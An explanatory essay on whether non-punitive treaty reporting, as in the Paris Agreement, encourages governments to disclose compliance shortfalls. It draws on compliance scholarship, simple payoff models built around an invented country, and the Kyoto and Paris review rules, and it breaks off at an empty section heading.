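# Non-punitive treaty reporting and the incentive to disclose shortfalls honestly

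## What is a treaty self-report, and what makes a reporting system non-punitive?

A treaty self-report is a government's account to the other parties of how far it has kept its promises under an agreement. Governments file such reports on greenhouse gases, ozone-destroying chemicals, the wildlife trade, working conditions, nuclear material and human rights. Some reveal a shortfall, meaning any failure to do what the government promised, whatever the reason. An admitted shortfall can lead to sanctions under some agreements, but the parties to others, such as the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, have ruled out punishment. They rely on facilitative review, in which experts try to explain a problem and offer help without assigning blame. Supporters of this approach argue that governments will conceal their failures if they fear sanctions and admit them if they expect help.

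### The path of a report

Norvia, an invented country, has joined a treaty on an industrial solvent and promised to use no more than 100 tonnes a year. Last year its factories used 130.

Norvia's environment ministry first has to find that out from private firms. In *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a study for the UN Environment Programme, Raustiala (2001) noted that industrial companies often hold the best data on ozone-depleting substances. Yet none of the ten treaties he examined required companies to report directly and regularly. The ministry therefore gathers the figures and sends a national report to the treaty's secretariat, the permanent staff that serves the parties. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, requires a report every year, and the Convention on Migratory Species requires one every three years.

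Secretariats also differ in what they do with the reports they receive. In 2001 the climate secretariat had the reports of the major industrialised countries analysed one by one, while the biodiversity secretariat wrote only a general synthesis. Fewer than half of the ten treaties had a real implementation review, in which experts look at the laws, regulations and agencies a government has set up to carry out its promises. For the rest, the secretariat mostly collected and circulated the reports.

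Compliance review is narrower. A committee, usually of government representatives, considers whether Norvia's 130 tonnes break the rule. It can do this only if the rule is precise enough to tell whether a country has broken it, and many environmental obligations are not. When Raustiala wrote, only the Montreal Protocol had a formal procedure of this kind, though the parties to the climate and hazardous-waste treaties were negotiating their own. The committee reports to the conference of the parties, a periodic meeting of all member governments, which decides what to do. The conference may ask Norvia for a plan, send money or advisers, issue a warning, impose a penalty if the treaty allows one, or do nothing.

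### Why governments report on themselves

In a treaty self-report, the evidence comes from the party under examination. The political scientist Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, started from the fact that a government knows more about its own compliance than its treaty partners do. She then distinguished detecting a violation from bringing it to light, and asked who has both the means and the motive to do each.

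In trade, an exporter that meets an illegal barrier notices at once and complains to its own government, which has reason to take up the case. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened to them, but their own government is responsible, so non-governmental organisations (NGOs) carry the information abroad. Foreign governments would be the victims of a secret weapons programme but cannot tell when one is under way, so they pay for an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks governments' nuclear accounts against records and the material itself. Harm from pollution is often invisible or hard to trace, and governments want to protect their citizens from foreign pollution while sheltering their own industries from the cost of cutting emissions. They therefore give treaty bodies little money or authority to investigate, and NGOs fill part of the gap.

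Self-reports cost less than inspections, and they also let governments avoid inspection themselves. A state that votes to let inspectors into other countries is usually voting to let them into its own. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) point out in *Information & International Agreements* that states write treaty rules for themselves, so each has an interest in watching the others and in keeping some room for its own opportunism.

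In their random sample of 235 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, 134 set up some system of monitoring. Of these, 76 stated that someone would collect compliance data, and in 53 the members themselves supplied it. Many of those 53 did not say who would verify the self-reports, meaning check them against evidence the reporting party does not control. Among agreements that relied on self-reports, three quarters of those on economics and human rights named no verifier, compared with a third of those on security. These numbers come from a draft, and the subgroups are small. They also describe only treaty texts, and parties sometimes develop more review in practice than they wrote down. Still, a government reporting under a typical agreement of this kind could not assume that anyone had the job of checking its figures.

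### Silence, delay, vagueness and falsehood

Norvia's government can avoid admitting the 30 extra tonnes by filing nothing, filing late, filing a report too general to assess, or writing "100".

Failing to report is the easiest problem to notice, since checking takes only a list of members and the deadlines. It is also common. Dai cites a US General Accounting Office survey, which found that only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990 under seven environmental treaties. A recent example outside treaty reporting is the Universal Periodic Review, which examines the human rights records of all 193 UN members in turn, according to *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a statement from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva-based NGO. On 10 November 2026 the United States failed to take part for the second time, which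 was clear without an investigation. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called on other governments to make sure that consequences followed, since they do not follow automatically.

Lateness is just as visible but carries less stigma when everybody is late. The UN Secretary-General found in 1992 that nearly all of the 164 parties to the main human rights conventions had at least one overdue report, and most had several.

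It takes an expert reader to detect vagueness in a report. When Japan sent its first report to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1980, the committee found it too general to be of much use. For the second report, in 1987, twelve Japanese NGOs obtained copies forty days in advance and published counter-reports, which the committee could compare with the official account.

A false figure can look exactly like a true one, so detecting it requires independent evidence, such as customs records, air measurements, a whistleblower's account or a factory inspection. A government determined to hide a shortfall therefore has good reason to file on time and in full, and a treaty body that judges its system by the share of reports received may be counting false reports as successes. The International Labour Organization has one of the best filing records, having received more than 80 per cent of the reports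 due in every year outside the Second World War. Dai links this record to the workers' and employers' representatives who sit alongside governments on the committee that reviews the reports. They can contradict an official account, and she argues that this prospect discourages misstatement. The filing rate alone cannot prove that part of her argument, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on a promise of lenient treatment.

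### Why shortfalls happen

Norvia may have missed its target because it lacked the capacity to meet it, because somebody made a mistake, or because the government deliberately put the solvent ahead of its promise. The case for non-punitive reporting is strongest where such deliberate choices are rare.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the classic statement of the view that deliberate violation is rare. It traces most apparent violations to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. Capacity matters because a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent, for example, has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes legislation, technical judgement, officials and money. Limited capacity also affects reporting. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of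 the members had fully reported their consumption of the controlled chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, so punishing them would have produced no data.

Incapacity is a much weaker excuse elsewhere. Chayes and Chayes observe that even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

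A state can also use ambiguous treaty wording to cover a deliberate choice. A US-Soviet treaty on missile defences required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether these complied. The United States did not react, and the Soviet Union later built another radar about 700 kilometres inside its border. Some observers concluded that Moscow had been testing the limits.

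The two lawyers acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they present a tendency to comply as a working assumption. They support their claim that wilful breaches are infrequent mainly by appealing to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and citing a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only forty theoretically interesting cases of inconvenient commitments. This evidence is thin, and it is biased because violations that states hide successfully never enter the record. The Montreal Protocol example is much better evidence, but it concerns governments that had failed to report, so it cannot show how many of the submitted reports were true.

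The reviewers in Norvia's case see the same 130 tonnes whether the cause was incapacity, error or choice. Money and training can fix incapacity, and a correction can fix an error. Neither remedy changes the mind of a government that preferred to use the solvent, and such a government has a strong incentive to claim that it couldn't afford to comply.

### What "non-punitive" takes away

A known shortfall can have three kinds of consequence. A formal penalty is a measure that a treaty body imposes, or authorises others to impose, because a party broke the rules. Examples include fines, trade restrictions and the suspension of treaty privileges. A loss of benefits occurs when partners stop cooperating of their own accord, or when a lender or investor goes elsewhere. Political and reputational damage includes criticism abroad, trouble with voters at home and more difficulty concluding the next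 agreement.

A non-punitive reporting system removes only the formal penalty, both for shortfalls that a government admits and for those that others discover. The other consequences can still be serious. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) reviews a large literature on agreements that hold because each side would lose future gains if the other walked away. She reports Douglas Gibler's finding that governments which break an alliance are much less likely to secure new ones during the rest of their time in office. She also describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. She cautions that survey opinions do not translate easily into votes, but a minister deciding whether to admit Norvia's overrun will still think about the opposition and the newspapers as well as the treaty committee.

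These categories can overlap. An official blacklist, for example, is a formal act that works entirely through reputation. Koremenos and Raustiala treat how a treaty responds to shortfalls and how it gathers information as separate features, and a system without penalties can still have tough inspectors. Raustiala concluded that soft, "managerial" methods are important but that effective compliance reviews also contain disincentives.

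### Three designs

A non-punitive system removes punishment for everyone, whereas leniency reduces it only for those who confess. Competition authorities use leniency against price-fixing cartels. A firm that comes forward gets a reduced fine or none, while firms that are caught pay in full. The penalty difference is the gap between the penalty for a violation that others find and the penalty for one that the violator discloses. If the full fine for Norvia's 30 tonnes is $10 million and a leniency rule would cut it to $2 million, the penalty difference is $8 million.

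| Design | Fine if Norvia discloses | Fine if others discover it | Penalty difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for anyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Same penalty either way | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Lower penalty for disclosure | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million |

Suppose also that outside inspectors would uncover a false report one time in four. If the penalty is the same either way, confessing costs Norvia $10 million and lying costs an average of $2.5 million, so its government has a strong reason to lie. Under leniency, confessing costs $2 million, which is slightly cheaper than lying. But if inspectors would catch only one false report in ten, lying would cost $1 million on average, and the discount would no longer be enough to make confessing cheaper.

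Under a system with no penalties, Norvia faces no formal loss whether it reports its overrun or hides it and is found out. Its decision then depends on what the table omits: the embarrassment of admitting the overrun, the worse embarrassment of exposure, and any help on offer. If the treaty fund pays for new equipment only in countries that report their overruns, a government that lacked the means to comply has something to gain from honesty, but one that never intended to comply may have little use for the equipment.

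## Why would the threat of punishment make governments hide shortfalls?

Supporters of non-punitive reporting combine a claim about why governments fall short with a claim about how they react to threats. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. Most shortfalls come from incapacity, unclear rules or the slowness of social and economic change, and few from a decision to cheat.
2. Money, advice and clearer rules cure shortfalls of that kind, and penalties add nothing.
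3. Reviewers can help only with the shortfalls they know about, and they depend largely on governments to tell them.
4. A government that expects a penalty will conceal a shortfall that it would otherwise have admitted.

If all this is true, a treaty body that gives up penalties loses little deterrence and learns much more about what is going wrong.

### The managerial school

The claims about what causes shortfalls and how to remedy them come from Chayes and Chayes. Their critics named this position the managerial school because its members see a shortfall as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

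The two lawyers expect governments to comply by default. Officials have too little time to reconsider every promise, so they follow the existing rule unless a colleague persuades them to break it. Governments also help write the treaties they join, often after years of bargaining at home and abroad, so the terms tend to suit them. Most officials accept that treaties are legally binding. Some violations will still occur, and the lawyers compare these to speeding on American highways, where the police tolerate an average speed perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and try only to keep the excess within bounds.

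They would reserve coercion for egregious cases, which they expect ordinary diplomacy to identify. Reviewers ask a government to explain itself, then answer each excuse with help or a clearer rule until a wilful violator has no excuses left. Their example is a radar the Soviet Union built 700 kilometres inside its border. Moscow at first called it a space-tracking station, which the missile-defence treaty did not cover, but after years of argument it acknowledged the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Washington had also added pressure by linking the dispute to progress on further arms agreements.

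Chayes and Chayes object to sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, but they do not argue that threats make governments less candid. They attribute missing reports to low priority at home or a weak bureaucracy. If they are right, removing penalties will do little to get reports from governments that file nothing.

The premise about candour therefore needs support from elsewhere, and it is a familiar one in the regulation of companies. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy on self-audits, starts from the argument that firms can inspect themselves more cheaply and effectively than a regulator can, but hold back for fear that the findings will count against them. On this account, the threat of punishment discourages inspection before anyone writes a report. If Norvia's environment ministry expects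 a fine for every tonne over 100, it has a reason not to count too carefully, so that it has no known shortfall to hide.

### Easy promises and hard ones

The main reply comes from the enforcement school in political science. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that governments generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, but deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary.

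They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so a good compliance record may show only that they promised little.

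To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A limit of 100 tonnes of solvent is shallow if Norvia's factories would have used 105 tonnes without it, and deep if they would have used 300.

Their model has two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent that agree to equal cuts. Both gain if both keep the bargain, but each could temporarily do better by raising its own tariff while the other's stays low. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only punishment is that the injured country stops cooperating for a time. Two periods of this are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Those figures depend on the assumed payoffs and an interest rate of 5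 per cent, but the general pattern is that deeper commitments need heavier punishment when countries can gain by cheating.

The historical evidence for this is suggestive. The second US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so complying with it was not hard. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, a favourite example of the managerial school. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified it, and economists who studied the figures concluded that polluters had been ready to make those cuts voluntarily. When governments deepened their cooperation on trade in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators more automatic. Some cases point the other way, such as the treaties that removed whole classes of missile from Europe without providing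 for penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet system had already changed what Moscow wanted, which may be true but is hard to test.

They also give examples of violations that poverty or confusion can't explain. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, limited the size of warships. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. According to Robert Kaufman, whose history they use, Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics prevented an effective response to the ones it knew about. So governments misstated their tonnage even though exposure brought little punishment, probably because a rival who knew the true figure could have built ships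 to match.

Both schools cite the history of oil pollution from tankers as support. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains largely ignored them because nobody could measure what went overboard. In 1978 governments adopted a rule requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to how easily inspectors can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports also gained the power to detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day per ship. Because the two changes came together, this case doesn't show how much each contributed, but neither looks sufficient alone.

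This reply is an objection to the premise that shortfalls are rarely deliberate, or at least to extending it from undemanding treaties to demanding ones. It does not count against the premise about candour, because a penalty might be the only thing that makes governments keep a demanding promise and still lead them to lie when they break it.

### Help backed by penalties

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, tested both schools against the European Union's record and found support for each. Some violations clearly came from incapacity. Finland faced 290 proceedings in 1996, mostly because the self-governing Åland Islands were slow to pass the necessary laws. The number fell to 44 in 1999, after the government found a way around the problem. Other violations had more to do with governments' interests. When the EU set out to complete its internal market around 1990, the new rules threatened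 industries that governments had long protected, and governments put these rules into national law more slowly than EU rules in general. Limited capacity could also explain this delay, since parliaments had to pass more than 200 measures in a few years.

The EU uses what Tallberg calls a management-enforcement ladder. Its institutions first pay for adjustment and explain the rules, then monitor governments, take persistent violators to court and, as a last resort, seek fines. Between 1978 and 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened 15,577 formal proceedings, and only 11 per cent reached the European Court of Justice. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed daily fines in 21 cases, and the Court had to impose only one, over waste dumping in Crete.

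Most governments therefore gave way early, but they had been doing so long before the EU gained the power to fine them in 1993. Better evidence that penalties work comes from cases governments had already lost in court. Before 1993, they left a growing number of judgments unimplemented, some for many years. The new power helped get these judgments implemented, including one against France that was eleven years old.

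Tallberg thus disputes the premise that penalties add nothing to what assistance achieves. In the ozone regime, too, reviewers settled most problems through discussion and assistance, but they resolved Russia's persistent violations only after associated institutions threatened penalties. However, Tallberg's evidence reveals little about how penalties affect candour. The Commission learns of suspected violations from its own inquiries and, more often, from complaints by citizens and firms, so it does not depend on governments to admit them. The effect of penalties on honesty matters much more for a treaty body that relies on self-reports.

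### A condition for disclosure

A simple inequality can illustrate when a government that has fallen short would admit it. Nobody has measured its terms, and the numbers below are invented.

Norvia is over its limit and can either disclose this or carry on in secret. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- A, the help that a government receives if it discloses
- s, the penalty after disclosure
- L, the cost to Norvia of what its disclosure reveals to rivals
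- G, the gain from continuing in secret
- p, the chance that others find the violation
- S, the penalty if they find it

Assume that the gain ends as soon as Norvia discloses or others find out. Disclosure is then worth A − s − L. If Norvia hides, it keeps G with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it loses the gain and pays S. Hiding is therefore worth (1 − p)G − pS on average, and Norvia does better to disclose when

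A − s − L ≥ (1 − p)G − pS.

Suppose G is 1, p is 0.5, and L is 0, which means rivals learn nothing useful. Help is worth 2 where the treaty offers it.

| Design | A | s | S | Value of disclosing | Value of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties, with help | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Disclose |
| Same penalty either way, with help | 2 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −2 | Hide |
| Leniency, with help | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | −2 | Disclose, by a wide margin |
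| No penalties, no help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Hide |

Supporters of non-punitive reporting are right that the penalty of 5 makes Norvia hide its shortfall, since Norvia discloses it when that penalty is removed. But Norvia also hides its shortfall in the last row, where there are no penalties. Removing punishment takes away one reason to hide, but Norvia's reason to disclose came from the help.

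Rearranging the terms shows why:

A + (pS − s) ≥ L + (1 − p)G.

The bracket contains the whole effect of penalties. If the penalty is the same whether a government confesses or is caught, the bracket is negative unless detection is certain, because a government that stays silent might avoid the penalty. In the example, the bracket is −2.5. Abolishing penalties for everyone raises it to zero, and leniency for governments that confess raises it to +2.5.

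A uniform penalty does not always lead to concealment. With help worth 2, Norvia would still disclose its shortfall under any uniform penalty up to 3, or under the penalty of 5 if the chance of detection were at least two in three. However, even with help and no penalties, Norvia would do better to hide the shortfall if disclosure gave rivals information that harmed it by more than 1.5.

The cause of a shortfall affects A and G. Incapacity usually means a high A and a low G, an error means a G close to zero, and a deliberate choice means a low A and a high G. The two schools in effect disagree about how large G usually is, and Downs and colleagues expect it to grow as treaties become more demanding. Any of these results may fail if G is enormous or nobody could collect S, as when the hidden activity might bring a decisive strategic advantage.

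Embarrassment can take the place of a formal penalty. In the last row of the table, which has no penalties and no help, suppose bad publicity lowers Norvia's payoff by 0.5 if it admits the overrun and by 3 if it is exposed as a liar. Disclosing is then worth −0.5 and hiding is worth −1, so Norvia discloses. Even under a treaty without formal penalties, hiding a shortfall can therefore be punished more than admitting it, provided that the public judges a cover-up more harshly than a confession and that someone has a fair chance of uncovering it.

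### The earlier decision to violate

In the example so far, Norvia has already exceeded its limit. But if it knows in advance how the treaty body will treat a confession, it will consider that when deciding whether to comply. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for cases where protection from the consequences of an act makes people more willing to commit it.

Suppose that compliance is worth zero to Norvia. Under the design with no penalties and with help, it can violate the treaty, confess and gain 2. Leniency with no penalty for confessing gives the same result. With neither penalties nor help, it can violate the treaty, keep quiet and expect to gain 0.5. Norvia expects to lose by violating only under the uniform penalty of 5, where the better of confessing and keeping quiet is still worth −2. The uniform penalty is therefore the best design for deterrence, although it is the worst for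 honesty. These figures understate the temptation to violate because they leave out whatever Norvia gained before it had to report.

Members of the managerial school can reply that a government does not choose to be incapable, so there is no decision to distort. That is fair for a country that has no customs laboratory and cannot afford to build one. But capacity depends partly on budgets, and a finance minister who expects a shortfall to bring foreign help has less reason to pay for inspectors now.

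Honest reporting and good behaviour are therefore separate goals. *Optimal enforcement policy and firms' emissions and compliance with environmental taxes* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2006) separates them in a model of pollution taxes, where each firm chooses both how much to emit and how much to report, and an agency tries to minimise emissions. A treaty body could likewise improve its members' reports while their conduct gets worse.

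One partial remedy is to stop reserving help for members that fall short. Suppose the treaty fund pays 2 to every member and withdraws the money from any member it catches lying. Complying is then worth 2 to Norvia, and so is admitting a shortfall. Hiding a shortfall gives Norvia an even chance of keeping both the money and the gain, so it is worth 1.5 on average. Norvia still does better by admitting a shortfall than by hiding it, and it no longer gets a bonus for falling short. Withdrawing the money is effectively a penalty, and a practical one. Tallberg cites a comparative study of environmental agreements that found enforcement tools worked when governments used them, especially when the sanction was withdrawing assistance.

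### What to charge for a confession

A treaty body that can impose penalties can also reconcile honesty with deterrence by reducing the penalty for governments that confess, without waiving it entirely. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), two economists at Harvard Law School, worked out how large the reduced penalty should be in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They name only one other article on self-reporting in the law enforcement literature, which Malik wrote independently and published in 1993.

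In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act that brings them some benefit. An authority inspects each person with probability p and imposes a fine of S on those it finds guilty. A violator therefore expects to pay pS, and commits the act only if the benefit is at least that large. If violators can instead confess and pay a lower fine, s, without being inspected, they will do so as long as s is no more than pS. If the authority sets s equal to pS, violators pay the same on average as before, so the same people commit the act, but they now report themselves.

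In the earlier example of a $10 million fine and a one-in-four chance of detection, lying costs $2.5 million on average. If confessing costs slightly less than that, a violator has reason to confess but still pays almost as much as it would expect to pay by lying. Charging nothing would also bring confessions, but the violation would then be free.

Self-reporting also saves the authority money. Suppose 40 of 100 firms break the rule. Without confessions, inspectors who check a quarter of all firms make 25 visits. If the 40 violators confess, inspectors need to check only a quarter of the remaining 60, which takes 15 visits. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any scheme that relies on inspections alone, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at lower enforcement cost. They count the cost of processing confessions as a disadvantage of self-reporting. An advantage is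 that a cautious violator may prefer a certain charge to a gamble with the same average cost, in which case the authority can set the charge somewhat above pS.

Norvia could also confess to only part of its violation, reporting 110 tonnes instead of 130 and hoping that a small admission satisfies the reviewers. Kaplow and Shavell address partial confession by considering violations of differing seriousness. In their best scheme, a party that admits the gravest violation pays the highest charge and faces no inspection, while a party that admits a lesser one pays less but may still be inspected. Parties that report full compliance face the most frequent inspections.

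Suppose that admitting 30 excess tonnes costs $2.5 million, admitting 10 costs $1 million, and the most Norvia can pay is $10 million. Inspectors should then check one in four of the clean reports and one in six of those that admit 10 tonnes. If Norvia admits only 10, it pays $1 million for certain and runs a one-in-six risk of paying another $9 million. On average it pays $2.5 million, the same as if it had admitted all 30.

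The disclosure condition differs slightly from Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which the violator has already had the benefit and keeps it either way. Here secrecy lets the gain continue, and Norvia gives up G when it discloses. The charge for confessing must therefore be lower to make up for that loss, though any help from the treaty body allows a higher charge. With G at 1, p at 0.5 and S at 5, the expected penalty for hiding is 2.5. Without help, the highest charge that still brings a confession is 2. With help worth 2, it is 4, and Norvia's expected payoff is −2 whether it confesses or hides. That charge deters as strongly as the uniform penalty of 5, and a charge just under 4 also gets an honest report.

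A domestic regulator can apply this method more easily than a treaty body can, because it has inspectors and can collect fines, and because a firm that confesses to it does not usually reveal anything to a military rival. The evidence on cartels bears on whether real violators respond to such offers. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the authority must also keep inspecting parties that report full compliance, even though in theory all of them are telling the truth. If it stops, the probability of detection, p, falls to zero and violators no longer have a reason to confess. Governments that report full compliance may not see why they should accept inspectors when a neighbour has just admitted a shortfall.

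A treaty without penalties cannot use the method. If the penalty S is zero, the expected penalty pS is also zero, so any charge for confessing would give governments a reason to keep quiet. Such a treaty can still reward disclosure with help, but deterrence has to come from how voters, lenders and other governments react to what the reports reveal.

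## Has the Paris Agreement's non-punitive design produced honest reports?

Governments have tried both punitive and non-punitive climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, had penalties for countries that exceeded their emissions limits, while the Paris Agreement has none. The comparison is rough because the two treaties also place different requirements on different groups of countries.

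### Kyoto's penalties

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community for 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which applied penalties fixed in advance. For every tonne a country emitted above its limit, 1.3 tonnes were deducted from its allowance for the next period. The country also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it lost the right to sell emission allowances.

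In practice the enforcement branch dealt mostly with accounting. Expert reviewers examined each country's annual emissions inventory, and if a government did not correct a serious defect they found, the branch could suspend the country from emissions trading. It suspended Greece in April 2008 because the country's system for compiling its inventory fell below the required standard, and restored its trading rights that November after Greece fixed the system. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later went through much the same process. Reviewers found the defects in all these cases; no government had disclosed them voluntarily. The cases suggest that a penalty can improve reports if it applies to the quality of the report and reviewers can see what is wrong. They provide little evidence about whether governments skewed figures in ways reviewers could not see.

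No country ever incurred the 30 per cent deduction, though Canada was the obvious candidate. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by its own inventory they were about 17 per cent above that level in 2009. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave Kyoto. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion, and complained that the treaty put no limits on the two largest emitters, China and the United States. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the period ended.

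Canada published the figures showing its shortfall and then left the Kyoto Protocol. The disclosure condition omits the option of leaving, but that option limits what any treaty penalty can achieve. If leaving the solvent treaty would cost Norvia $3 million in lost goodwill, it will leave rather than pay a $10 million fine. Kyoto's deduction was an even weaker penalty, because it would have come out of a later allowance and Canada had already refused to accept a later limit. Kyoto's history is therefore some evidence that penalties drive members out of a treaty, but almost no evidence that they make members lie.

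### How "non-punitive" entered the Paris Agreement

The "non-punitive" wording is older than the Paris Agreement. At the end of the 2000s, the United States and other industrialised countries wanted international experts to examine the climate reports of large developing countries, which China in particular regarded as an intrusion. Governments settled the dispute at a conference in Cancún in 2010 by agreeing that the examination would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". In Paris, they replaced the separate reporting systems for rich and poor countries with a single one and kept the protective wording.

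Article 13 of the Paris Agreement sets up the reporting system. Every two years a party files a biennial transparency report, which contains an emissions inventory and the information needed to track progress towards the party's own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Experts review each report, and other governments then question the party at a public session. Article 15 adds a committee of twelve experts to help parties carry out the agreement and to promote compliance with it. The committee must work in a way that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive".

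The need to win participation is enough to explain the agreement's non-punitive design. The United States had never ratified Kyoto, and Japan, Russia and Canada had refused limits for its second period. The Obama administration wanted an agreement that the president could join without a Senate vote, which in practice ruled out binding emissions targets. Developing countries, which had no limits under Kyoto, were about to accept much the same reporting duties as rich ones. A promise of no punishment made joining safer for all of these countries, whether or not they believed that punishment makes governments lie.

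### The dispute over who could open a case

The Paris Agreement left later negotiations to decide how the committee would receive cases and what it could do with them. Two policy briefs published before those negotiations ended set out the options. Biniaz, a former lead climate lawyer at the US State Department, wrote *Elaborating Article 15 of the Paris Agreement* (2017). Rajamani, an Indian scholar of international law, wrote *Elaborating the Paris Agreement* (2017) for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American think tank. Rajamani thanks Biniaz for comments, so the briefs are not fully independent. Neither brief attributes positions to particular governments.

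Both report general agreement that a party should be able to refer itself. The dispute was over who else could open a case.

| Who opens the case | Reason in favour | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| The party itself | Respects its autonomy | If this is the only route, the committee may never have a case |
| Another party | Covers failures that a party does not raise itself | Looks adversarial |
| The expert review, automatically | Rests on findings of fact | Could make parties less open in their reports |
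| The secretariat | Can see at once which documents are missing | Could draw its staff into political choices |
| The committee | Can weigh the circumstances | Could use its discretion unevenly |
| The conference of the parties | Suits problems that many parties share | Unsuited to individual cases |

Rajamani's objection to the automatic route is the closest either brief comes to the argument about candour. She warns that if the review of reports led automatically to the committee, parties might have an incentive to be "less forthcoming" in that review. This differs from the claim that penalties cause concealment, because governments had already agreed that the committee could not punish anyone. If she is right, even a committee without penalties can discourage candour, presumably because governments dislike its attention. She offers this as a caution about design and gives no evidence for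 it.

Biniaz writes that parties are "unlikely to raise their own non-compliance", though she is describing a system that had already ruled out sanctions. This is awkward for supporters of non-punitive reporting, because if fear of penalties were the main thing keeping governments quiet, she should have expected self-referrals.

Penalties could make governments less ambitious, though neither brief makes this argument. Downs and colleagues pointed out that governments choose what to promise, and under the Paris Agreement each party writes its own climate plan. A government that expected a fine for missing its target could set an easier one. This is a reason not to penalize missed targets, but it has no bearing on whether governments report truthfully.

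Negotiators also disagreed about what the committee could do once it had a case. Rajamani's list of options starts with advice and referral to a funding body, moves on to action plans, and ends with a declaration of non-compliance or suspension from the agreement's carbon market. Some negotiators saw a declaration as a punishment, others as a statement of fact. Help was contentious too, since a government might use the committee to get funding ahead of others.

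Biniaz suggested a compromise in which any party could ask for help with any provision, but the committee could act on its own initiative only where a duty was binding, precise and easy to check. Her examples were a climate plan or report that missed its deadline and a report that did not follow mandatory guidelines.

### What the 2018 rules allow

In December 2018, at a conference in Katowice, Poland, governments adopted rules close to that compromise. The committee may not impose penalties or sanctions, and it may not act as a court. A case can begin in four ways:

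- **A missing document or appearance.** The committee opens a case without asking for consent if a party has no current climate plan, has not filed a mandatory report, has not taken part in the questioning session, or has not sent required information about future climate finance. It may not examine the content of a plan or report in such a case.
- **A defective report.** If a party's report departs from the guidelines in ways that are "significant and persistent", the committee may take the matter up, but only if the party consents. It works from the recommendations of the expert reviewers and the party's written comments on them.
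- **Self-referral.** A party may send the committee a written submission about its own difficulties with any provision.
- **A systemic problem.** The committee may draw the attention of the conference to a difficulty that many parties share.

After opening a case against a party, the committee notifies it and asks for an explanation. It may then hold a consultation, connect the party with sources of money and expertise, make recommendations, or suggest an action plan. Its most severe step is a "finding of fact", an official statement that, for instance, a report did not arrive. The committee can issue one only when a party has failed to submit a document or to appear.

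The rules are softer than Biniaz's proposal on defective reports, because they require consent. Defective reports are also the ones whose truth could come into question.

Suppose a country promises in its climate plan to hold its emissions to 100 million tonnes but emits 130 million. The committee automatically opens a case if the country files no report, but not if it reports either the true figure or a false 100 million. Expert reviewers might notice that the false figure does not fit the country's fuel statistics and recommend a correction, but the committee could pursue the matter only with the country's permission. Under these rules, a government that files a false report therefore faces less scrutiny from the committee than one that files nothing.

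Self-referral has a weakness, because a party gets advice and introductions to funders whether it refers itself or the committee opens its case. In the earlier example, Norvia received help only if it disclosed. If governments that are found out also receive help of value A, the expected payoff from hiding rises by pA, where p is the probability of being found out. For a missing report, p is 1 because the secretariat can see the gap, so a government gets the same help if it waits. Since writing a submission takes some effort, a government with a late report has no reason to refer itself.

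### The record of filing and replying

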